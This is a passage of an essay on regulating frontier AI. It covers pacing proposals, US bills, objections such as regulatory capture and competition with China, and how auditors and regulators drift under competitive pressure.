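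The letter shows that some people inside the companies would welcome a common limit, which could make it easier for executives to accept one, but it leaves open how to set the limit. One person in the same discussion admitted having no idea how to pace AI or measure its speed. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, considers this the central problem, because people can easily support pacing while imagining different policies. He expects governments to attempt pacing eventually and warns that they will adopt a flawed version if nobody has worked out a better one. Amodei's essay, published 12 days after Leicht's, specified the length of a wait but not how an agency would measure whether safety had kept up.

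Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Casar wants to outlaw AI "too powerful for humans to control", and that some safety experts think Amodei's rules would not stop the most dangerous advances. Companies covered by a ban would no longer have superintelligence as a prize to compete for. However, officials would have to recognise an uncontrollable system before anyone had built it, which would be difficult.

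Republicans have also made proposals, including an AI regulation bill that Representative Celeste Maloy of Utah put forward in August, according to KSL's *Can we keep AI from risking national security?* (2026). But most federal legislation has stalled, and Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, writes that Amodei's ideas have met a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects more activity after Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027. They would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

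### Objections to common rules

Rules can protect the companies that are already ahead. A compliance programme that costs $50 million a year takes 0.1 per cent of revenue at a company earning $50 billion, but 5 per cent at one earning $1 billion. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video startup Argil, who fears that incumbents with large legal teams would write the rules and keep others out. Mark Zuckerberg has argued that companies should police themselves without anyone's permission or a "cartel".

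The best reply is to exempt small companies, as Amodei proposes, and to tie the rules to what a model can do. A startup that builds a video product would then have no new duties, but one that trains a model able to break into well-defended networks would. That seems right, because the danger doesn't depend on the size of the company. New frontier developers would still face a real barrier, which governments could lower by paying for the first tests.

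Anthropic's conduct makes the suspicion harder to dismiss. Diario TI reports that a bill the company drafted, which became known in October, would have overridden state AI laws. In a November essay quoted by Lotz, Amodei argues that a federal law should "primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling" so that states can go further. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI believes that Anthropic's lobbying aims at minimal oversight, whatever its essays advocate. Legislators can judge a rule on its merits without trusting the company that proposes it, but they should compare Amodei's essay with the company's private draft.

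Another objection, from Le Pogam, is that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who would control it. Those officials could use the power to block a model for purposes other than safety. In Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department over military uses, for example, an official able to stop the company's next training run could have put more pressure on it to give way, using a safety power to weaken a restriction on those uses.

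Legislators could limit that risk by requiring published criteria and written reasons, letting companies appeal quickly to a court, and making each order expire unless the agency renews it. It is easier to argue that the agency would be competent than that it would use its power with restraint. The UK's AI Security Institute has shown that a public body can test frontier models well, although its staff underestimated how soon a model would solve their hardest test network.

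Some developers may stay outside any arrangement. Scientific American quotes one doubter of a voluntary slowdown who said that "Elon Musk would never slow down". If that is true, it is a reason to use law, which also binds developers who would not volunteer. National law cannot bind a developer abroad in the same way, but the EU's rules apply to any company that offers a model in Europe, including Chinese companies. Those rules can do little about copies of open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

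The most common objection in Washington is that rules would give China the advantage. It has some force. If each legal wait lasts 20 to 30 days, six of them would add up to four to six months. Amodei puts the American lead at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases, so a slowdown in the United States alone could use up much of that lead.

Amodei's reply is to slow China's progress as well. According to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026), he would block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment, stop Chinese companies from using foreign data centres remotely, and protect American models from theft and distillation, in which a developer trains its model on another model's answers. He asked Congress to pass the Match Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act to do this. Diario TI reports that new American rules on remote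 access to chips have already led Nvidia to suspend shipments to south-east Asia.

This answers the objection if the controls delay Chinese developers at least as much as the waits delay American ones, but nobody has shown that they would. Legislators could review the length of the wait whenever new evidence appeared on the size of the lead.

### How outside controllers can drift

Outside controllers can come under the same pressures as the companies they supervise. In Rasmussen's shipping example, competition neutralised the insurers and national administrations, which could happen even without corruption. A shipowner pays the classification society that inspects the ship, and can switch to another society or register the ship in a country with lighter rules. When profits are low, strict inspectors lose customers to lenient ones, and every inspector learns how strict it can be without losing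 business. Each concession an inspector makes may look reasonable, as each shortcut taken on board does.

AI auditors could follow the same course. An auditor with four clients that pay $20 million each would lose a quarter of its income if one left after a harsh report. An evaluator who needs a developer's permission for access also has a reason to stay on good terms with that developer, and this concern affected some editorial decisions in the outside inquiry into the Hugging Face attack.

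Public supervisors have drifted too. The Federal Reserve's April 2023 review of the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank concluded that Fed supervisors had identified some of the bank's weaknesses but had not made the bank correct them quickly enough. The review also found that a policy change had made supervision less assertive. Amodei cites bank supervision as the precedent for embedded evaluators, so its failures deserve as much study as its methods.

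Legislators can remove part of the pressure. A regulator could assign auditors to developers for fixed terms and pay them from a levy on the whole industry, so that no developer can choose a lenient one. A second team could repeat a random sample of audits. Regulators could test the auditors with planted faults, which would reveal a decline in audit quality before an accident did. A federal minimum would stop states from competing for AI companies by relaxing their rules.

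The regulator needs checking as well. After years without a serious accident, a government might cut the regulator's staff or let exceptions become routine, as happened at NASA. The number of models a regulator blocks is a poor measure of its rigor, because a low number could mean that developers have become careful or that officials have become lenient. Staff hours per model, the time between an incident and an inspection, and the results of repeated audits would be more informative. Evaluators and auditors should be able to send these figures directly to the legislature.
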